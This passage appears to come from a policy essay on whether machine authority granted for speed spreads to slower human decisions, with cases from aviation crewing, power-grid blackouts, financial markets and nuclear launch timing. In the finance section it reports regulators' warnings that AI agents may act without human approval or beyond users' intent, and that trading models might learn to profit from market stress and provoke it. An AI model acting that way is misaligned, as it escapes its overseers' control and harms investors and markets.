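Some evidence favoured the proposal. Crews in the simulator handled an engine fire as well after a solo period as they did otherwise, although few crews took part. The manufacturers had not supplied details of all their planned systems, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well those would work. The finding applies to current cockpits and does not prove that one pilot could never be enough.

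The economic case was also weak. Rutten and colleagues expected the change to add equipment and training costs. They expected no significant savings unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours, and they did not expect regulators to do that.

EASA treated the proposed solo period of 150 minutes as a new kind of operation that needed its own evidence, though it could have been seen as a modest extension of existing practice. European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

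EASA accepted the conclusion and now wants proof that new cockpit technology is beneficial with two pilots on board before it considers removing one. It had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The 2026 edition of its safety plan lists the research as completed and the related rulemaking, now about "smart cockpits", as on hold. Work on AI in aviation continues separately, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne in September.

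Pilots' unions claim much of the credit. ALPA's president told Francis that two and a half years earlier there had been talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026. The unions lobbied regulators, won letters of support from 190 members of the House and 35 senators, and prepared to oppose reduced crews at ICAO's 2025 assembly, where supporters of the idea submitted no paper. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, argued there that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot compensate for a missing pilot. On 6 December 2026 the ITF brought cabin crew, controllers and ground staff into the campaign.

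Unions' opposition is weak evidence about safety because they have jobs to protect, but EASA's own contractors raised many of the same concerns, even though EASA had been exploring the idea with manufacturers. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), a group that includes aviation doctors, also raised many of them in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*. The rule is also more practical than a requirement for "appropriate" human judgement, because anyone can count the pilots, and whoever wants fewer must show that the result is equally safe.

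Regulators have even restored the second pilot on some smaller jets. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that let one person fly certain Cessna Citations, which affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The FAA cited fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions, *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) reports. These are business jets, many of them old, so their accidents are weak evidence about a modern A350. The breaches are more relevant, because single-pilot airliner flights would also depend on conditions that a tired crew might ignore, such as waiting 35 minutes before a newly woken pilot takes the controls.

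## Electricity grids: can fast machines and slow human decisions stay apart?

Decisions about a power grid can take anywhere from a tenth of a second to a decade. Machines have made the fastest ones for about a century, so machine authority justified by speed has had plenty of time to spread to the slower ones.

### Who decides, from milliseconds to years

Generation has to match consumption at every moment. If it falls short, the generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value of 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe or 60 in North America. Much of grid control consists of keeping generation and consumption in balance.

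| Layer | Timescale | Who decides | Main reason for automating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | A few cycles, or about a tenth of a second | Relay, with settings that engineers chose | People are too slow |
| Generators' response to frequency | Seconds | Controller on each generator | People are too slow |
| Central control signals | Every few seconds | Control-centre computer | Constant small corrections |
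| Dispatch | About every five minutes | Computer, which dispatchers can overrule | Cost |
| Day-ahead scheduling | Hours | Computer proposes and staff adjust | Cost |
| Planning | Years | Companies, regulators and the public | Mostly not automated |

The governor, which controls a generator's speed, is older than the grid, and James Watt fitted one to a steam engine in 1788. With a typical setting, if the frequency of a European grid drops by 0.25 hertz, the governor raises the generator's output by a tenth of its capacity, provided it has that much to spare. Central signals then bring the frequency back to normal and keep the flows between neighbouring grids on schedule. People can make this central adjustment too, though less precisely, and operators used to do it by hand, watching a meter and adjusting a power station.

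Dispatch, which sets how much each power station produces, is a better test of whether the speed argument spread. People have time to do it, but computers took it over anyway.

Suppose two stations must supply 1,000 megawatts (MW) between them. At an output of P megawatts, one more megawatt-hour costs 20 + 0.04P dollars at station A and 30 + 0.02P dollars at station B. The total cost is lowest when these two figures are equal, because otherwise shifting some production to the station with the lower figure would save money. They are equal when each station produces 500 MW, at a total cost of $32,500 an hour. If a dispatcher instead asked A for 700 MW and B for 300 MW, customers would notice nothing, but the cost would rise to $33,700 an hour, or about $10.5 million more over a year.

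The US Energy Policy Act of 2005 defines economic dispatch as running power stations "to produce energy at the lowest cost" while serving customers reliably. Utilities did the calculations for decades with tables and special slide rules, but computers do them better when there are hundreds of power stations and each line can carry a limited amount of power. Day-ahead scheduling, which determines which stations to start, has much the same purpose. This fits the view that cost drives automation regardless of how quickly decisions must be made, and it means that the use of automatic relays did little to give machines authority over the five-minute dispatch decisions.

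### Who gets disconnected

If a large power station fails, the other generators may not make up the loss quickly enough. Relays then disconnect blocks of customers. This is called load shedding, and it is an automatic stop, like a trading halt on a stock exchange.

How quickly the frequency falls depends on the energy stored in the spinning generators. If f is the normal frequency, S the shortage in megawatts and E the stored energy in megawatt-seconds, it initially falls by

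f × S / (2 × E) hertz per second

In a hypothetical European grid with 10,000 MW of demand and 50,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, engineers have set relays to disconnect 500 MW of customers at each of three thresholds.

1. A 1,500 MW power station fails, and the frequency starts to fall by 0.75 hertz per second.
2. After 1.3 seconds it reaches 49 hertz. The relays disconnect the first block, which leaves a shortage of 1,000 MW and slows the fall to 0.5 hertz per second.
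3. After another 0.4 seconds it reaches 48.8 hertz. The second block goes, and the fall slows to 0.25 hertz per second.
4. After another 0.8 seconds it reaches 48.6 hertz. The third block goes, generation matches demand again and the fall stops.

The whole sequence takes about two and a half seconds. In practice the governors on other generators would help, and the last block might keep its power.

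No dispatcher could disconnect circuits in time, but people made the hardest choice long beforehand. Engineers and regulators set the thresholds, and local network companies chose which circuits to disconnect first. They had months to consider which hospitals to protect and whether the same neighbourhoods would always lose power. The relay controls only the timing of the disconnection, and people decide when to reconnect everyone. In August 2019 a fall in frequency in Britain cut off more than 1 million customers for nearly an hour, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), an article from the UK Energy Research Centre.

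But the choice can become outdated. A circuit that supplied 10 MW to homes when a company put it on the list may now have 12 MW of solar panels on its roofs. On a sunny day, disconnecting it would make the shortage 2 MW worse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that European investigators want load-shedding schemes to recognise such circuits and leave them connected. Setting limits in advance keeps people in charge only if someone checks those limits again as the grid changes.

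### 2003: relays that mistook an overload for a fault

On 14 August 2003 a blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began with slow human failures, and machines then spread it.

FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, lost its control-room alarms to a computer fault at 14:14. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of its main lines sagged into overgrown trees and short-circuited, and relays correctly disconnected them. The power moved to other lines and soon overloaded one of them, Sammis-Star. That line tripped just before 16:06, so the operators had about 25 minutes after the third failure to reduce its load.

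The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of customer load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had enough time to do this but did not try. Without alarms, they did not understand how serious the situation was. FirstEnergy also had no automatic scheme to cut load when voltage was low. Its low-frequency scheme disconnected about 1,750 MW around Cleveland, but only after 16:10, when it was too late.

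Sammis-Star had no short circuit when it tripped. To see why its relay acted, it helps to know how the relay recognises a fault. It divides the line's voltage by its current to get the apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z drops sharply. The relay has three settings, or zones:

- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and trips without delay.
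- Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and trips after a slight delay.
- Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and waits one or two seconds, in case the relays closer to the fault fail.

A heavy overload also lowers Z. Before the Sammis-Star line tripped, the voltage at one end was about 91 per cent of normal and the current was 120 per cent of the line's rating, so Z was about 76 per cent of its value at normal voltage and rated current. That was low enough to fall within zone 3, so the relay tripped the line as designed.

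Over the next five minutes, zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays with similar settings, tripped another thirteen important lines. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units. An overloaded line can often stay in service for 20 or 30 minutes before it sags into something. The investigators thought that without these trips the grid might have held together for 15 minutes to an hour, though they could not be sure, and that this would have been long enough for somebody to notice the problem and shed load. Operators who had already missed the problem for 25 minutes might well have missed it for 15 more, but the trips took away their chance to catch it.

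Opponents of creep should worry about this failure. People gave relays authority to act on short circuits because those leave no time to consult anyone. The relays also acted on overloads, which normally do leave time, though nobody had decided that they should. Whether this counts as creep depends on how use of the lines had changed since engineers chose the relay settings. Some people told the inquiry that companies were sending more power over longer distances than the grid's designers had planned for. If so, normal operation had moved closer to the point at which a relay would respond as if there were a fault, while the relay's authority and the reason for it stayed the same.

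The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended changes for both automatic equipment and human operators. It supported a review of zone 3 relays on all lines of 230 kilovolts and above, and wanted to include important lower-voltage lines. It also supported studies of where automatic load shedding at low voltage would help, which would give machines a larger role. It recommended legal protection for operators who shed load under approved guidelines, since fear of lawsuits could make them hesitate. It also wanted clear definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions, so that everyone would know who had to act. FirstEnergy had to develop the ability to cut 1,500 MW of load within ten minutes of an order, automatically or manually.

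These proposals are consistent once sorted by the time available. They call for machines to act when people could not respond in time, and to leave overloads alone long enough for operators to deal with them. A later North American standard for relays, PRC-023, which regulators approved in 2010, makes this a rule. Relay settings must "not interfere with system operators' ability to take remedial action", and under the standard's most familiar test a relay must not trip a line carrying up to 150 per cent of its four-hour rating. This is a rare example of a written rule that takes authority away from a fast machine because people have time to decide.

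### 2025: people doing a machine's job

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal was nearly the reverse of machines taking over slow decisions, because people were making decisions by hand that had come to require more speed than they could manage.

The problem was high voltage. Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage, and some generators can do this continuously. Shunt reactors, which are large coils connected to the grid, also absorb it, but in Spain people had to switch them on and off.

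ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the official investigators' briefing, and Power Magazine give the following sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes; operators calm them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb at many points in Spain |
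| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each group of generators had been absorbing reactive power, so when it disconnected, the voltage rose further and the next group disconnected too. The grid fell out of step with Europe's 22 seconds after the first large loss of generation. About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was on at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time. They had switched some of it off only minutes earlier, when the swings had pushed the voltage down.

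Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help. Its designers had prepared for too little generation, whereas this collapse came from too much voltage, which disconnecting customers can make worse. As in 2003, some protective equipment also acted too quickly. Some generators disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand, or disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let the spike pass.

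The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed generators that had not absorbed reactive power as the rules required. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid the American research institute to produce, is more critical of the control room. Both sources have an obvious interest in the dispute, but they agree that switching reactors is a poor substitute for continuous control.

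EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators switched off 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. The software that checks whether a grid can survive its next failure typically runs every five to 15 minutes, so operators working at that pace could take a dozen or more actions between checks. People were nominally in full control, but they were changing the grid faster than anybody could work out the consequences.

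### Was the remedy more automation?

Fast machines and slow human decisions can be kept partly separate in electricity grids. The investigators recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, generators that respond to voltage by themselves wherever possible, and emergency schemes that react to fast changes in voltage. Speed is a strong reason to automate all three, because the decisions had to be made within seconds. The task had become faster, so handing it to machines would not extend their authority to decisions that leave time to deliberate.

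Other recommendations would give people more time or make machines less likely to act too soon. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, although some generators could disconnect at that level. The investigators want Spain to keep to the usual European maximum of 420 kilovolts, which would leave more room between a high reading and a collapse. They also want grid operators to check generators' protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days. None of this is binding, since the panel can only make recommendations.

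Spain has already changed how its power stations control voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025) authorised the first renewable plants to provide continuous voltage control in October 2025. By May 2026, power stations totalling 14.5 gigawatts, including 6 gigawatts of renewables, could follow a target voltage, according to pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026). The grid operator chooses the target and the plant's equipment holds it, so the slow decision stays separate from the fast one.

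Automation would not have fixed the mistakes made before the blackout. According to EPRI, a generator became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it, although staff had hours to find another. The number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. Renewable plants could have helped too, but the rules did not require them to. UKERC notes that the grid operator had spotted this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

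Cost also affected decisions that were meant to be about safety. EPRI, citing the grid operator's report, writes that operators took emergency measures "in order of competitiveness rather than effectiveness". It adds that operators in other recent incidents around the world felt unable to depart from the mix of power stations that the market had produced. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the operators had formal authority over dispatch, but much of the real authority lay with a calculation of the cheapest mix. Deference to that calculation threatens slow human decisions on the grid more than the relays do, and it has little to do with speed.

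### AI in the control room

Grid operators mostly describe AI as an adviser. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers forecasting, planning and real-time operation. In the control room, the software would give operators "real-time insights and recommendations" so that they could make better decisions more quickly. ERCOT cites speed as a reason for the software to advise operators, not as a reason to let it act.

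The rules also assume that a person is in charge. North American standards require certified operators in the positions that run the main grid in real time. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, and requires that people be able to oversee and override it. But Europe has no common licence for the people who would do this. EPRI reports that some grid operators train staff entirely on the job, and that the industry is behind aviation and nuclear power in training.

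AI is also entering much slower work. In April 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, announced a project with Google to use AI on applications to connect new power stations. These applications can take years. The argument for AI here is again about volume, because the problem is a long queue, which more engineers would also shorten. Software that prepares an application for an engineer has no authority to approve it, though it may influence what the engineer notices.

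Fast machine action and slow human decisions are harder to keep apart when an operator has five minutes to relieve an overloaded line and software recommends what to do. PRC-023 keeps the relay from tripping the overloaded line during those minutes, but it does not ensure that the operator uses them to check the advice. A faster tool could have been valuable in Spain, where operators acted faster than their software could keep up. But EPRI also found that existing training simulators cannot reproduce how modern grids fail, so an operator may first see such a failure in a real emergency and have little basis for rejecting the software's recommendation.

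## Financial markets: who made time short, and can rules give it back?

The shortest deadlines on a power grid come from physics, but most of those in a stock market come from rules and competition among traders. Nothing physical forces anyone to buy a share within a microsecond (a millionth of a second). If people created this time pressure, they may be able to remove it.

### An automatic stop for a falling market

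On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent, still its worst day. Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, in which large investors used a formula to decide how much to sell as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices down further, which triggered more sales under the formula. A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that portfolio insurers had sold the equivalent of about $4 billion of shares that day through futures, which are contracts to trade at a later date.

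Brady's task force recommended circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too far. A halt would give firms time to check that everyone could pay, and investors time to think. Exchanges could also use it to attract buyers by publicising the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

A market circuit breaker quickly and automatically halts trading so that people have time to decide what to buy or sell when it resumes.

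The first version of the circuit breakers, in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, which was then nearly 12 per cent. As the index rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage fall. When the breakers first stopped the market, on 27 October 1997, the threshold was 350 points, which was only 4.5 per cent. The current thresholds are percentages.

| Rule | Trigger | Result |
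|---|---|---|
| Whole market, level 1 | The S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous close | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| Whole market, level 2 | 13% | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| Whole market, level 3 | 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Price band on a large company's shares | The price reaches a limit 5% from its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds | 5-minute pause in that share |

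The bands are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares. Nobody approves a halt when it happens, but exchanges and regulators argued over these numbers for months beforehand.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greece. The Dow was down about 1.5 per cent by 2 pm, according to testimony by Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That September, staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, published a joint report on what happened next. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500.

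1. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. Its algorithm aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their own risk.
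3. They also traded rapidly with one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The price fell about 3 per cent in a few minutes.
4. Other buyers withdrew. By 2:45 the remaining offers to buy were worth about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 on balance.
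5. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software detected that waiting sell orders could set off a cascade, and it paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
6. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose. The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and staff then had to decide whether to continue. Some firms withdrew from the market. Each automatic pause was sensible, but together they removed the buyers, and in some shares the only orders left were placeholders at prices such as one cent or $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

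The market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading because the Dow was down about 9 per cent at its lowest, short of the 10 per cent threshold then in force. After 2:30 pm, even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading.

The five-second pause is often credited with ending the fall. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, wrote that the pause led to the recovery by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause, according to the futures industry association FIA. But CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened without it.

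The pause was also too short for most people to think. Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, called for "deep breath mechanisms" that give markets time to restore order. But in five seconds a program can recalculate its prices, while a fund manager can hardly read a headline. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

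The fund company created much of its own time pressure. It had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price. On 6 May it sold the same number in 20 minutes. The company had a reason to want protection that afternoon, but nothing required it to sell so quickly without a price limit. Its sale was not the only possible cause of the crash. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and American authorities said that he had contributed to the crash.

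Regulators responded with more automatic stops. About 30 shares in the S&P 500 had fallen at least 10 per cent within five minutes, and a pilot scheme was introduced to halt trading in such shares for five minutes, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’*. The current price bands replaced the pilot in 2013. Unlike the pilot, they block trades outside set price limits.

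### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through an error that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) begins its account in 2003.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function in the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones, but left the code on its servers. The function relied on a counter to stop it once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the setting that had switched on the old function. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

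When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began processing customers' orders with the old function, which no longer stopped when it should. It sent millions of orders to fill 212 from customers, leaving Knight with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion.

Knight's staff had time to prevent this. The firm's systems sent them 97 emails mentioning the old function, starting 89 minutes before the market opened. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

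Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, which the unwanted positions would have passed in about a second at their average rate of growth. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. At one point staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

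The SEC found that Knight had broken the agency's 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that keep orders from exceeding limits set in advance. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

Knight's staff were formally on the loop, but they did not know how to stop the system they were watching. The market access rule delegates only a limited task to the machine. People have time to set the maximum amount, and the machine only has to refuse orders that would exceed it.

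### A race built into the rules

In 2010 a company called Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, as Budish recounts in *Viewpoint* (2023). Faster connections soon made it obsolete. No company's long-term prospects change in three milliseconds, so why was such a small advantage worth so much?

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on how exchanges process orders. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for $10.01, and public news then raises its value to $10.06. The firm tries to cancel its offer while its rivals try to buy at the old price, a practice called sniping. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so one of them has to be first. If five firms, including the one that made the offer, are equally fast and see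 the news at the same moment, the firm that made the offer loses the race 80 per cent of the time.

Firms that make offers recover these losses by charging investors more. Let h be half the gap between a firm's buying and selling prices, which is what an investor pays per share to trade. If a investors arrive each hour and the value jumps b times an hour by an amount J, then in the simplest case competition leads to

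a × h = b × (J − h)

With 100 investors and 10 jumps of 6 cents, h is about 0.55 cents. Investors pay this even though no trader knows anything the others don't. The equation does not include the firms' speed, so if they all become twice as fast, the prize stays the same even though each firm has paid for new equipment.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They found about one race a minute for each of the largest companies' shares, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2. They estimated that the races were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, and that ending them would make trading 17 per cent cheaper. They extrapolated the worldwide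 figure from one exchange, so it is rough.

This is a nearly pure case of the rivalry argument, like the earlier example of a shrinking window. But unlike rival armies, traders are subject to an exchange that can slow them all down.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and hold an auction at regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit from its speed only when news arrived in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, or 0.1 per cent of the time. Even then, several fast firms would have to outbid one another, so they would compete on price. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) added that such markets would probably be less vulnerable to small flash crashes.

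A tenth of a second is still too short for a person to decide anything, so computers would continue to place the orders. But Budish points out that programmers currently have to choose between checking for errors and being fast. With regular auctions, a program could spend a few milliseconds checking its orders at almost no disadvantage, and Knight's software could have benefited from such a check.

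Exchanges have had little reason to adopt the proposal. U.S. exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and data, according to Budish. In a model by Budish, Lee and Shim, the first exchange to switch would attract business, but others could copy it, and competition would then eliminate its profits. All exchanges may therefore keep the current system even if investors would be better off without it. A regulator could require the change, or perhaps just reward the first exchange to try it.

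### A delay of 350 microseconds

The American exchange IEX adopted a milder remedy. It delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, according to InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026). During that delay, IEX's software can detect price changes elsewhere and update certain orders before a sniper reaches them.

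The SEC (2016) approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016, and IEX then moved shares onto the exchange in alphabetical order. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) uses this gradual move to compare shares that had already moved with those that had not. Trading costs fell on average, and fell most for shares that had traded heavily on IEX before. Prices also reflected new information better on average, although this result was mixed. IEX's access delay may not account for all of these changes, because other traders also had to start honouring IEX's prices when it became an exchange. *Order protection through delayed messaging* (Aldrich et al., 2017) presents a theoretical model that similarly predicts a delay will generally lower trading costs.

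A delay on one exchange could still harm investors elsewhere. Traders with better information may take their orders to exchanges without a delay, where firms will then charge more to protect themselves.

Critics also object that a delay favours some professionals over others. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued the SEC over its 2025 decision to let IEX use the same delay for options. Citadel's lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The SEC had acknowledged that some of IEX's market-makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, would benefit directly, as Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* reports. But if those firms lost less to snipers, investors would pay less to trade with them.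 An appeals court rejected all of Citadel's arguments in May 2026, according to Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options* (2026).

Some exchanges that had opposed IEX's application soon planned delays of their own, according to WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown*. In 2019 the CFTC allowed an exchange to introduce short delays in gold and silver futures, although two commissioners raised concerns (National Law Review, 2019).

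None of these delays gives people time to deliberate. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, roughly 700 times as long as IEX's delay. The SEC accepted the delay because it was "de minimis", too short to impair access to the exchange's prices. In its order on options, the SEC noted that investors "do not typically trade in microseconds", according to Global Trading's *IEX*. An exchange that made everyone wait a minute would fail this test, and other exchanges could ignore its prices.

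### When a halt makes people hurry

A circuit breaker gives people minutes to think, but it may also make them hurry beforehand. Suppose an investor would prefer to wait, and selling now would lose them d compared with a calm sale later. If being trapped by a halt would cost them c, and the chance of a halt is p, selling now makes sense when p × c is greater than d. As prices approach the threshold, p rises and more investors sell, which raises p again. This is known as the magnet effect.

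China's experience in January 2016 is the strongest evidence for a magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell before a trading halt. A new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 per cent. The breaker closed the market on its first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the index reached the second threshold within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator blamed the magnet effect and suspended the breaker the next day. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, but with only two percentage points between the pause and the closure, investors had good reason to rush. After the 1997 halt in New York, the Dow similarly fell another 200 points within half an hour of reopening and reached the second threshold.

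The American thresholds are now further apart. The 7 per cent breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and on none of those days did the market fall by 13 per cent during trading. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no apparent harm. Its members were not neutral, because they had helped design the system. Still, the contrast with China suggests that the spacing of the thresholds matters.

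Stopping one share at a time causes a different problem, because a pause that gives people time to think can also take away the information they need. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold other shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when they could not trade the shares it held.

### From making trades to choosing them

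Machines also help decide what investors hold and who gets a loan. If the speed argument had spread from trading to these slower decisions, machines should have appeared in trading first. But the American company Fair, Isaac sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958, about 18 years before the New York Stock Exchange introduced electronic order routing.

Lenders gave reasons other than speed for using credit scores, mainly that they were cheaper, more consistent and better at predicting who would repay. In 1996, the mortgage company Freddie Mac promised in the title of its report on automated underwriting to make lending "simpler and fairer". Customers like quick answers, but American law generally gives a lender 30 days to respond to a completed application. A person could easily meet that deadline, so it does not explain why lenders automated these decisions.

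The people who formally approve loans can still lose real authority to scores. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. It held that producing a score counts as an automated decision under data protection law if the bank relies heavily on it, even though the bank makes the final decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real rather than formal authority.

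In investing, too, cost explains much of the change. Index funds, which buy the shares in an index without judging each company, spread from the 1970s because they charged less than human stock-pickers and usually did no worse. Automated advisers later attracted small investors with low fees. Investors adopted portfolio insurance because it promised protection from losses, not because people were too slow to decide how many shares to own. In 1987 this rule for a slow decision created a fast crisis, whereas critics of the speed argument fear that machine authority will spread from fast decisions to slow ones.

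A single AI agent could combine the two kinds of decision by researching a company, deciding to invest and placing the order. So far, regulators describe modest uses. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55 per cent of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reported in December 2025 that its members most often used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information. The case for using AI this way rests on volume and cost, since a larger staff could read the documents too.

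Regulators worry more about what AI might do in future. FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what their users intended, and suggested that firms restrict what agents can do and decide when a person must approve their actions. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely, though it did not report having observed this. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee criticised regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach and called for stress tests based on AI-related shocks.

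The market access rule already covers some of this, because it applies to a broker's orders whether a person, an old program or an AI agent produced them. It can stop an agent from buying a billion dollars' worth of shares by mistake, but not from building a poor pension portfolio through orders that are each affordable. Somebody would have to review the portfolio to notice the problem, and they would usually have weeks to do it.

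## Nuclear launch and strategic missile defence: can a limit hold when time is short?

As far as public sources show, no country has handed the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine, although the Soviet Union came close. If deadlines alone determined who decides, machines would have taken over this decision decades ago, because nobody can pause a missile attack the way an exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes to let people think.

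### How long a president has

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The president gets only part of that time, because other people have work to do before and after the decision:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute.
2. Officers check whether the warning is real. They look for confirmation from ground radar, which is unlikely to make the same mistake as a satellite, but radar cannot see the missiles until they rise above its horizon several minutes later.
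3. Commanders join a conference call and brief the president on the attack and the options.
4. The president chooses an option and confirms his identity with a code.
5. The order goes out to the crews, who can launch land-based missiles within a few minutes.

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and other estimates go up to about ten. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which might leave the president almost no time.

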